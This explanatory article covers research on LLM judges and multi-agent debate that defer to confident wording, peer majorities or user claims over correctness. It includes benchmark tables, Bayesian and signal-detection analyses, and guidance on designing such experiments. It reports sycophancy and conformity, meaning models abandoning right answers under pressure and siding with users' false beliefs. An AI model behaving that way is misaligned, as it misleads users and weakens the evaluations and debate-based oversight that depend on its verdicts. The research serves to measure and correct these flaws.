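# Confidence Cues and Deference in LLM Judges and Multi-Agent Debate

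## What does it mean to defer to confidence instead of correctness?

Large language models (LLMs) now grade each other's answers and debate hard questions with each other. In both roles, they take in how sure a speaker sounds as well as what the speaker says. Suppose a model has to pick the better of two answers to the question "What is the first prime number greater than 50?" One answer begins "I'm not sure, but" and gives 53, which is correct. The other gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty", which is wrong because 51 is 3 times 17. If the model picks 51 but would have picked 53 without those phrases, it has deferred to confidence instead of correctness.

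*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that contains this pair. When the right answer carried a hedge and the wrong one a firm phrase, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose correctly in 52.2% of pairs, compared with 77.0% when neither answer carried such a phrase. The larger GPT-4o fell only from 93.3% to 90.3%. Even without these phrases, the small model got nearly a quarter of its verdicts wrong, so a wrong verdict alone doesn't prove deference.

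### Judges and debates

An LLM judge is a language model used to score an answer or choose between answers. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer at a time, often with a reference answer, and returns a score or a verdict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well models grade human mathematics, associates this format with tasks where a score must be meaningful on its own, and names reward modelling (producing scores that another model learns from), grading against a rubric, and feedback to students. A pointwise judge can also check each step of a process before the next one begins, as in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026).

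In pairwise judging, a judge compares two answers and picks the better one. Developers use this format to collect preferences for training, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also lists automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback as uses. A pointwise judge, which scores one answer at a time, has to decide whether a hedge makes that answer less correct, while a pairwise judge can accept both answers as correct and still choose the one with firmer wording. Datta and Baitalik (2026) named this pattern in the title of their paper, *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*.

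Most judges today give their verdict once and probably never hear an objection, according to *Jagged Judges* (2026). It describes one exception, a moderation appeal, in which the affected person, or a model acting for them, argues against the decision and the judge reconsiders. The party making the appeal has a stake in the outcome, and the judge hears how confident that party sounds.

In adversarial debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a separate judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, and researchers study it mainly for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which two powerful systems dispute whether an output is correct and a human judges. Debate is meant to help a judge who could not have found the answer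 alone tell which side has the better case. Experiments often replace the human with a weaker language model, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests both kinds of judge.

Collaborative debate has no outside judge. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a vote or consensus then determines the group's answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each model first answers independently. In every later round, each model sees all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and may change its answer. A majority vote over the last round decides the result. Developers use debate to get better answers from existing models by using more computation at answer time, an approach called test-time scaling. Because every model reads the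 others' answers, one model's misplaced certainty can influence all the others.

### What counts as a cue

A confidence cue is any feature of a message, apart from the reasons given, that signals how sure the speaker is. The plainest cues are epistemic markers, phrases that state certainty or doubt. Lee and colleagues sort them into strengtheners, such as "very confidently", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure". To count markers in bulk, researchers use word lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "perhaps" and "might" as hedges and words such as "clearly" and "definitely" as boosters. It excludes a match if a negation appears in the three preceding words, so "not clearly" isn't counted as confidence. Speakers can also signal confidence more exactly with numbers, by claiming to be 25% sure or, as in the debates of Zhu and colleagues,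 by attaching a score from 0 to 10 to an answer.

Assertive tone is harder to define, because a statement with no markers of certainty or doubt already sounds sure. The firm answers in EMBER contain added words of certainty, whereas Datta and Baitalik treat the direct answer as the assertive version and put "I think" or "probably" in front of it to make the hedged one. Two experiments on "confident" answers may therefore have compared different kinds of text.

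Length and speaking order can suggest knowledge without directly expressing certainty. A long answer can look like the work of someone who knows the subject, and among people, an early answer can be a real sign of knowledge. In experiments by Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), reported in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, the member of a pair with stronger evidence typically suggested an answer first. In a pairwise prompt, the order usually reflects only how someone assembled the text.

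Nonverbal cues to confidence include voice, gesture, gaze and response time. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* reviews research showing that confident speakers talk faster, louder and at a lower pitch, with falling intonation at the end of a sentence, and that listeners hear these features as confidence. *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021) found that people judge both certainty and honesty from the same pattern in the melody and rhythm of speech, so someone who sounds unsure may also sound dishonest. A model that receives only a transcript gets none of these cues unless the transcript describes them.

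### Sounding sure, being sure and being right

The confidence a model expresses in words can differ from the probability it assigns to its answer internally, and both can differ from how often it is right. Researchers estimate the internal probability mainly from the scores the model computes for each possible next word, or by asking the same question several more times and counting how often the new responses contradict the original answer. If a model answers 51 and then contradicts that in seven of ten repeats, the second method gives an internal confidence of 0.3, however firmly the model phrased its original answer.

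In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) applied the resampling method to 13 models on 11 datasets. For each marker, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences containing it, then checked whether that average held for new questions. The average was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model, when the new questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from another. The averages for different markers were also close together.

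Most models kept their markers in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences. A listener can probably learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from which hedge it picks. Even the presence of a hedge may be a habit of style. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) measured markers of performed hesitancy, as distinct from genuine doubt, and found them about twice as dense in LLM text as in human text. Expert and non-expert writers used them at nearly the same rate.

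Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. When a well-calibrated speaker says "80%" about a hundred answers, roughly eighty of them are correct. A model's internal scores can be close to calibrated even when its verbal confidence is not. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) rescaled the scores of Google's Gemma 3 12B on questions about city latitudes and got within 0.09 of its actual accuracy on average. Zhu and colleagues describe models' verbal confidence as systematically too high.

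A model that answers 51 with great certainty may have high internal confidence in a false answer, or it may be nearly undecided and phrase everything firmly. The listener sees the same sentence either way, and needs to know how often sentences like it are true.

### When confidence deserves weight

Deferring to a confident speaker is often sensible. Pulford and colleagues give the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and found one much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably state her preference more confidently, and Ben does well to take that confidence as a sign of knowledge and go along, even if she never explains her preference. They call this the confidence heuristic. It works under two conditions: the speaker and listener want the same outcome, and the speaker's expressed confidence rises with their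 knowledge. A used-car dealer who promises that a car has five good years left fails the first condition, so the buyer discounts the promise. Listeners also tend to revise their trust when feedback shows that a speaker is poorly calibrated.

Adversarial debate breaks the first condition by design, because one of the two debaters has to defend the wrong answer and gains from sounding certain about it. In collaborative debate the participants share a goal, but their confidence may still be poorly calibrated.

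Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, states exactly how much weight a cue deserves. In odds form it reads:

P(right | confident) / P(wrong | confident) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(confident | right) / P(confident | wrong)]

The first fraction on the right-hand side is the listener's prior odds that the answer is right, before hearing the speaker's tone. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the speaker sounds confident when right divided by how often the speaker sounds confident when wrong. A listener with no initial view has a prior probability of 0.5, so the prior odds are 1. If the speaker sounds confident on 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The posterior odds are then 2 to 1, and the probability that the answer is right rises to 2/3, or about 0.67. If the speaker sounds confident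 equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5, whether the shared rate is 40%, 95% or 100%.

The same arithmetic applies to hedges. With the rates of 0.8 and 0.4, this speaker hedges on 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a third, lowering a probability of 0.5 to 0.25. In a pairwise comparison, the two effects combine. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, one is firm and the other hedged, and both speakers follow these rates independently. The odds in favour of the firm answer are then (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.2) = 6, a probability of about 0.86.

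A judge that knew nothing about prime numbers, but had good grounds for those rates, should therefore pick 51. Its reasoning would be sound even though its answer was wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues more generally that whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the support available at the time, since credible evidence can point to a falsehood and an unsupported claim can happen to be true. If a judge that can factor 51 gives it a prior of 0.01, the same odds of 6 raise that only to about 0.06, and the judge should still choose 53.

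Deference is an error only when the listener gives a cue more weight than its link to correctness justifies. The clearest case is cue-driven deference, in which a cue shifts the listener towards a speaker's answer despite carrying no information about correctness (a likelihood ratio of 1). EMBER's pairs meet this condition because they attach firm and hesitant phrases to right and wrong answers alike. The judge cannot tell this from a single pair, and it may have learned from its training text that confident people are more often right. Whether its verdict is irrational depends on the information available to it. The loss of accuracy is the same either way, so a developer who relies on the judge has to ask how well confidence predicts correctness in the setting where the judge will be used.

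Kumaran and colleagues measured overweighting by comparing changes in Gemma 3 12B's confidence with those Bayes' rule prescribes. They gave the model two-option questions about latitudes, recorded its probability for the option it chose, and then told it another LLM's answer and accuracy. They invented this adviser, so they could set both at will. Suppose the model gives its own option a probability of 0.75, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other one. The odds on the model's option should drop from 3 to 3 × (0.3 / 0.7), about 1.29, which is a probability of 0.56, so an ideal reasoner would keep its answer. Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes when advice opposed its answer, and about 1.1 times as far when advice agreed. When the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, the model still switched more often than not unless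 its initial confidence exceeded about 0.77.

Those figures come from trials that hid the model's earlier answer from it. When the answer was visible, the model switched in 39.2% of opposed trials instead of 85.0%, so how readily it appeared to defer depended on what the prompt displayed. Stated accuracy is also easier to study than most cues because it gives the experimenter the likelihood ratio, which a phrase like "I am certain" does not. *BASIL* (2025) works around a related difficulty by comparing a model's revised probability with the one that Bayes' rule derives from the model's own earlier estimates. This tests whether the model is consistent, but not whether its estimates were accurate.

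### Majorities, titles and users

A model that switches to 51 because three of its four peers said 51 is deferring to the majority rather than to confidence, since the peers may all have hedged. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) explains that plain majority voting gives every participant the same weight, whereas the optimal rule accounts for each one's accuracy. Agreement can be good evidence when the peers err independently, but it is much weaker evidence when they are copies of one model with the same blind spots.

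Deferring to a source's title differs from deferring to confidence because a label such as "Professor" or "official reference" describes a source across many questions, while a confidence cue is supposed to vary from one answer to the next. Shapira and colleagues attributed the same false claim to different sources in multiple-choice questions for GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user.

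Sycophancy is the tendency to side with the user against better judgement. At least part of it seems to come from giving the user's claim too much weight, as models also do with other speakers, rather than from seeking approval, which has nothing to do with how sure anyone sounds. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private factual grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

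A model that defers less to users can also fail to revise its answer when it should. In one comparison, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when revising the answer was warranted, Opus 5 accepted a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

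## How can an experiment tell deference from good judgement?

In ordinary transcripts, confident answers tend to be right more often than hesitant ones. A judge that prefers the more confident-sounding answer will therefore beat chance and appear to have good judgement. Observing its choices in these transcripts can't show whether it is deferring to confidence or judging well, because the answers it accepts are on average both better and more confident than the ones it rejects.

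Confidence and correctness are more strongly linked in some speakers than in others. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on 24,500 answers to MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. The ratings averaged 99.5 when the model was right and 97.2 when it was wrong. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly across six combinations of model and dataset. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model's stated confidence is more closely related to whether it will stick to an answer than to whether the answer is true. A judge gains little by deferring to the confidence of speakers like these. With a better-calibrated speaker, though, an experimenter could not tell from the verdicts alone whether the judge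 was evaluating the argument or following the tone, so the experiment has to deliberately break the link between confidence and correctness.

### Crossing correctness with confidence

An experiment can separate deference from good judgement by writing a right and a wrong answer to each item, each in a firm and a hedged version. The firm and hedged versions of an answer give the same reasons and differ only in how sure they sound. If the judge sees all four versions equally often, firm answers are no more likely to be right than hedged ones. Comparing the firm and hedged versions of the same answer then measures how the judge responds to the confidence cue, and comparing right and wrong answers that sound equally sure measures how it responds to the content. EMBER's pairs follow this design, and an audio experiment can too, by keeping the transcript fixed and changing only the voice.

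Take an invented judge that sees one answer at a time and accepts or rejects it. These are its acceptance rates:

| | Firm wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong answer | 50% | 20% |

These calculations assume that half of the answers are right. If confidence tracks truth perfectly, every right answer is firm and every wrong one is hedged. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 85%. If every right answer is hedged and every wrong one is firm, the judge accepts 70% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 60%. If confidence and correctness are crossed so that all four combinations are equally common, its accuracy is the average of 90%, 70%, 50% and 80%, which is 72.5%.

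The judge behaves identically in all three tests. A developer who tried it only on transcripts where confidence matched correctness would expect 85% accuracy, but could get closer to 60% in debates where the more assertive model defended the wrong answer. Most real settings fall in between. For example, the speaker from the earlier Bayes example sounds firm on 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge would accept 86% of that speaker's right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 77%.

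### Sensitivity and criterion

Firm wording raises the invented judge's acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how observers pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes two things that could have changed. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is how much evidence it needs before it accepts any answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models:

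d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the hit rate, H, is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Signal detection theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some evidence that it is right, and that right answers give more on average. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence for right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations of the evidence. The criterion, c, is the position of the acceptance threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative for a judge that accepts readily and positive for a strict one.

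With firm wording, the hit rate H is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.5, so sensitivity d' is about 1.28 and the criterion c is about −0.64. With hedged wording, H is 0.7 and F is 0.2, so d' is about 1.37 and c is about 0.16. Sensitivity hardly differs, but the criterion is 0.80 lower with firm wording, so firmness has mostly made the judge more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. A developer might correct that by raising the threshold or removing the firm wording, whereas a large fall in d' would require a better judge.

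These formulas don't remove the confound by themselves, so they give the judge's correct sensitivity only when applied to crossed data. On transcripts where confidence tracks truth, H is 0.9 and F is 0.2, which gives a d' of 2.12. This is far above the judge's sensitivity with either wording, because the confidence cue helps the judge reach the right verdict.

They do help to show when deference improves accuracy. A judge of similar sensitivity that ignored the wording and put its threshold at the midpoint would be right about 75% of the time. The invented judge is right 77% of the time with the speaker from the Bayes example, and 72.5% of the time when firmness carries no information.

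Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a crossed experiment of this kind on a related cue. Five models judged restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or broke one, and when it broke one, a review in the prompt always exposed the error. Otherwise, the prompts differed only in whether each review named its restaurant and in how the recommendation's checking was described, which ranged from no description to a long walkthrough that claimed to have verified every requirement. Like an epistemic marker of confidence, such a walkthrough signals that the answer is safe, but it does so through a show of diligence.

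The models rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the wrong recommendations, however elaborate the walkthrough. But the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of right recommendations to rejecting 96% as the walkthrough became more elaborate. The display of rigour made the model stricter, whereas firm wording makes the invented judge more lenient. Accuracy would have fallen in both cases, so someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that the walkthrough had made the model miss errors. The effect appeared mainly in three open-weight models, while two versions of Claude Opus barely changed. Because the evidence of each error was always in view, the experiment cannot show what a walkthrough does when the error is harder to find.

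Signal detection theory fits language models only approximately. Its central assumption is that manipulating bias moves the criterion without changing sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on models deciding whether texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average, but sensitivity also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. The invented judge's change in d', about 0.09, is smaller than that, so it would not be worth interpreting.

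The simple formulas also assume that the evidence varies by the same amount for right and wrong answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal variation, which needs graded confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts. If a judge accepts every right answer, the formulas use z(1), which is infinite, so Chen and colleagues applied a standard correction that moves extreme rates slightly towards 50%. A d' computed from rates near 0% or 100% therefore depends partly on the correction.

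### Holding everything else fixed

Crossing confidence with correctness removes the link between them, but the firm and hedged versions may still differ in other ways that sway a judge. Order is the easiest to control, because the experimenter can present each comparison in both orders and average the results. This matters because changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average in *Represented but misread*, about as much as firm wording moves it in the invented example.

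Length is harder to control, because a hedge adds words. An experiment can give the firm version an equally long phrase of certainty, or include a version with neutral filler. Hu and Qu (2026) tested neutral filler on six small open-weight models in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Nobody proposed a different answer to the models, but when they were asked to double-check their answers, 10.3% of the right answers became wrong. When Hu and Qu instead added six neutral reminders, such as a request to review the question carefully, 19.7% did.

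The experimenter also has to check that readers perceive the intended level of confidence, since "I'm fairly confident" may sound firm to one reader and doubtful to another. A separate group of people or models can rate how sure each message sounds, without being told which version is meant to be firmer. In Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a scripted user contradicted eleven frontier models at three levels of stated confidence, and the effect didn't grow steadily with the level. Without ratings, a result like that could mean that the models ignored the level or that the phrases didn't convey it.

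If an experiment uses only one phrase for each confidence level, the result may be due to the phrase rather than the confidence it expresses. Using several wordings per level shows how much the answer depends on the wording. Huang and Zhang rewrote every one of their lines and repeated the test on 80 new items, and their main contrast remained, though it was somewhat smaller. When Hao and colleagues reworded their debate prompt without changing its meaning, the measured conformity rate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.2% to 25.6%. The reply format can also affect the result. Under pressure, Huang and Zhang's models became more likely to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, so an experiment that asked only "Was the action acceptable?" would have counted some of that shift as deference. Also asking whether the action was wrong cancels much of the shift.

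Finally, the test should include questions that the model answers correctly on its own. A model that doesn't know the answer may have no better evidence than the speaker's confidence. One correct answer doesn't establish knowledge, because it may be a lucky guess. Huang and Zhang gave the model each of their 240 moral stories 21 times before applying any pressure. These stories have no agreed right answer, so the repeats show only how settled the model's verdict was. Even 21 identical answers are statistically compatible with a 13% chance of the opposite answer on any one try.

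Contradiction moved the models about 40 percentage points more on stories where their own answers were divided than on stories where all 21 answers agreed. But there were so many unanimous stories that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that followed opinions most. An average over all questions hides this difference, so experimenters should report results for settled and unsettled questions separately.

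### Why a changed answer does not prove influence

Many debate experiments count how often a model changes its answer after reading its peers' answers, but some of those changes would have happened without the peers. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o each GPQA-Diamond question three times with identical prompts, and 22.4% of the pairs of responses to the same question disagreed. They then showed the model one of its own earlier answers, with no peer involved, and asked again. It changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

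Hu and Qu measured how much of an apparent response to peers remains after the peers are gone. They first recorded the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, then inserted text and asked again. In the lower three rows of this table, the inserted text asserted the same wrong answer six times:

| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
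| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The expert panel adds only 12.9 points to the bare assertion. The difference is 69 points when the panel is compared with the request to double-check, but most of that comes from the bare assertion. An experiment on the effect of a speaker's confidence needs an equally close baseline, which is the same answer in neutral words. The models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, so the size of the bare-assertion effect may not carry over to current frontier systems.

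*Not All Flips Are Conformity* adds the re-asking baseline to a debate. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately. Hao and colleagues kept the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed and for which they had second-round records, giving 5,200 cases across the five copies. Each copy then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its first answer. In the self-reflection condition, it saw only that answer. In the stance-only condition, it also saw the other four copies' answers, and in the full-reasoning condition, it saw their explanations as well.

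The copies changed 37.0% of their answers under self-reflection, 46.9% in the stance-only condition and 50.6% with full reasoning. Peers may not have caused all of the stance-only changes, because 1,342 of those 2,436 cases (55.1%) also changed under self-reflection, though not always to the same answer.

Hao and colleagues sorted the cases by the condition in which a change first appeared. They called it strict conformity when a copy kept its answer under self-reflection but switched to a peer's answer in the stance-only condition. They called it reasoning-only adoption when the copy kept its answer in both of those conditions and switched to a peer's answer only when given full reasoning.

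| Pattern | Cases | Share of all cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed under self-reflection | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |
| No change in any condition | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |

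Of the 3,277 cases that were stable under self-reflection, 29.3% showed strict conformity (95% confidence interval: 27.5% to 31.2%).

That rate rests on one self-reflection call per case, and a copy that kept its answer once might not have kept it a second time. In the published counts, there are 1,094 cases where the copy kept its answer alone but changed it after seeing its peers' answers, and 581 where it changed its answer alone but kept it after seeing theirs. If the peers' answers had no effect, chance differences between the two calls should make these counts about equal. The excess of 513 cases, roughly 10% of the sample, is good evidence that the peers' answers influenced the copies. But some of the 960 cases of strict conformity are probably ordinary instability, and a second self-reflection call would be needed to find out how many.

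Baseline rates of answer change also differ widely between models. Under self-reflection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its MMLU-Pro answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, it changed fewer of its own (47.8%). Subtracting its self-reflection rate from this rate would give a negative estimate of peer influence, even though 169 of its cases met the definition of strict conformity.

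Following peers was partly good judgement in this setting, at least for GPT-4o, because copies were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. The strict-conformity group made 349 corrections and 295 new errors, but it had fewer opportunities to make corrections. Of the 1,811 stable cases that began with a wrong answer, 891 had no peer with the right one. In the remaining 920, the copy adopted the right answer 37.9% of the time. Copies that began with the right answer switched to a peer's wrong one in 20.1% of 1,466 cases. These copies also tended to have more peers who agreed with them, and after Hao and colleagues adjusted for that support, the rates were about 33% for corrections and 24% for new errors.

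None of this measures deference to confidence, because the peers' answers included no statement of confidence. To test for it, an experimenter would have to present the same peer answers in both firm and hedged wording and compare the results.

### A solo baseline of equal compute

In a debate of several rounds, each model sees the others' responses but also gets more computation, so any improvement in accuracy may come from the extra attempts. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared debate with a reflection condition. In both conditions, three copies of a model worked through the same questions for the same number of rounds, but in the reflection condition the other copies' responses were removed from the message each copy received. The two conditions did not use exactly the same amount of computation, because debate prompts are longer. The experiment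 used three open-weight models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B-it) and 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety.

To find out when a peer's message takes effect, Batra and colleagues looked at multiple-choice responses in which a model changed its previous answer. They cut off its written reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. When made to answer before writing any reasoning, Qwen gave its eventual answer in 65.4% of its changes during debate, compared with 22.3% during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

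In many debate turns, the model's new answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any justification, although the transcript would show a reasoned change of mind. This is strong evidence of influence, because the reflection condition controls for the extra turn, but weaker evidence of deference, because the model might have switched immediately in response to a good argument.

A further test measured how separate parts of a peer's message changed the model's log-odds for the peer's answer over its own earlier one. On Qwen, the peer's answer without its reasoning raised the log-odds by 0.59, multiplying the odds by about 1.8. The reasoning without the final-answer line raised them by 1.31, multiplying the odds by about 3.7. The reasoning thus accounted for 69% of the combined effect on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. But the reasoning kept the peer's own wording, including any assertive phrasing, so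 this test can't show whether the models responded to the argument or to its tone. Separating the two would require comparing firm and hedged versions of the same reasoning.

Batra and colleagues crossed two features of the source while holding the message fixed. They described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and gave it a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong raised the log-odds by 0.56 on Qwen, 0.88 on Llama and 1.91 on Gemma. Changing the status raised them by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. The models gave more weight to the record than to the title, which a test that varied only the title could not have shown. A sensible listener would do the same, because a track record, if true, indicates how often the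 speaker is right.

Batra and colleagues measured the accuracy of the group's answer on questions with reference labels, excluding those on which any copy of the model gave an unreadable answer. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points on Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points on Llama, where the interval included zero. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would have inflated the gain to about three points, because most of them came in the opening round. But all three copies also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama.

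Batra and colleagues also measured how much evidence the copies' agreement provided. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness on the same question, three copies count as 3 / (1 + 2ρ) independent voters, which is three when ρ is 0 and about one when ρ is 0.95. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

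### What to report

Two rates describe what a cue or a peer does to a model's answers. The harmful flip rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, and the helpful flip rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. Both need a re-asking baseline alongside them. Their net effect on accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × helpful rate − a × harmful rate

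where a is the initial accuracy. Suppose that the helpful rate is 20% and the harmful rate is 10%. A model that starts at 40% accuracy gains 8 points, and a model that starts at 90% loses 7. The same behaviour looks like an improvement on a hard benchmark and like damage on an easy one, which is why the net figure is no substitute for the two rates.

A single flip rate is worse still, because it adds corrections and new errors together and counts both as yielding to the user. When a fairly confident user contradicted the models on Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated under pressure, whereas most of Haiku 4.5's flips came without any written work.

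The rate also depends on the kind of pressure. On the moral stories, GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when a user stated the opposite opinion and by 4.7 when a user only questioned its answer. Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the ranking under opposing opinions was almost uncorrelated with the ranking under questioning alone.

Accuracy can hide a cue's effect almost completely. The invented judge is right 75% of the time on hedged answers and 70% of the time on firm ones. The gap is only five points because firm wording raises the judge's acceptance of right answers by 20 points, which offsets most of the errors added when its acceptance of wrong answers rises from 20% to 50%.

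This shows up in the interaction of cue with correctness, which is the effect of firm wording on right answers minus its effect on wrong ones, here (90 − 70) − (50 − 20) = −10 points. A positive interaction would mean that firm wording helped the judge separate right answers from wrong ones. A negative one suggests the reverse, but it can also arise because right answers start closer to the ceiling of 100% and have less room to rise. If the invented judge's sensitivity (d') had stayed at 1.33 while its criterion (c) moved from 0.16 to −0.64, the interaction would still have been about −7 points. Experimenters should therefore report d' and c for each wording along with the four acceptance rates, from which readers can calculate everything else.

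Reporting both harmful and helpful adoption matters most when someone claims to have fixed the problem. Hao and colleagues took the fifth of their cases where a copy seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and told the copy not to change its answer merely because others disagreed. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points and helpful adoption by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Reporting only harmful adoption would have made the instruction look successful.

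## Do LLM judges prefer confident wording when the content is the same?

Most LLM judges that researchers have tested mark an answer down for expressing doubt, even when its content stays the same. Far fewer reward added certainty. The penalty tends to be small when the content makes the verdict clear, but it can be large when it doesn't.

### The EMBER benchmark

EMBER, the benchmark behind the prime-number example, contains 2,000 question-answering items and 823 instruction-following items. Its phrases of certainty and doubt come from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), who recorded how often language models produce each one in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Lee and colleagues took the 20 most frequent phrases of each kind for *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* and sampled them in proportion to their frequency. They told GPT-4o to insert the phrases into existing answers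 without changing the meaning, then checked the results by hand and corrected between 2% and 4% of them.

The question-answering part uses answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions, and that people had marked right or wrong. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and replies yes or no. These are the shares of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted:

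| Judge | Right: no marker | Right: firm | Right: hedged | Wrong: no marker | Wrong: firm | Wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

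Every judge accepted fewer answers, right or wrong, when they contained a hedge. Phrases of certainty also lowered acceptance slightly in most cases. Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favours answers with hedges or phrases of certainty, but their separate results for the two sets of questions show the same pattern as for the other judges. Their summary table appears to have swapped GPT-4-turbo's figures for right and wrong answers, so the row above combines the separate results instead.

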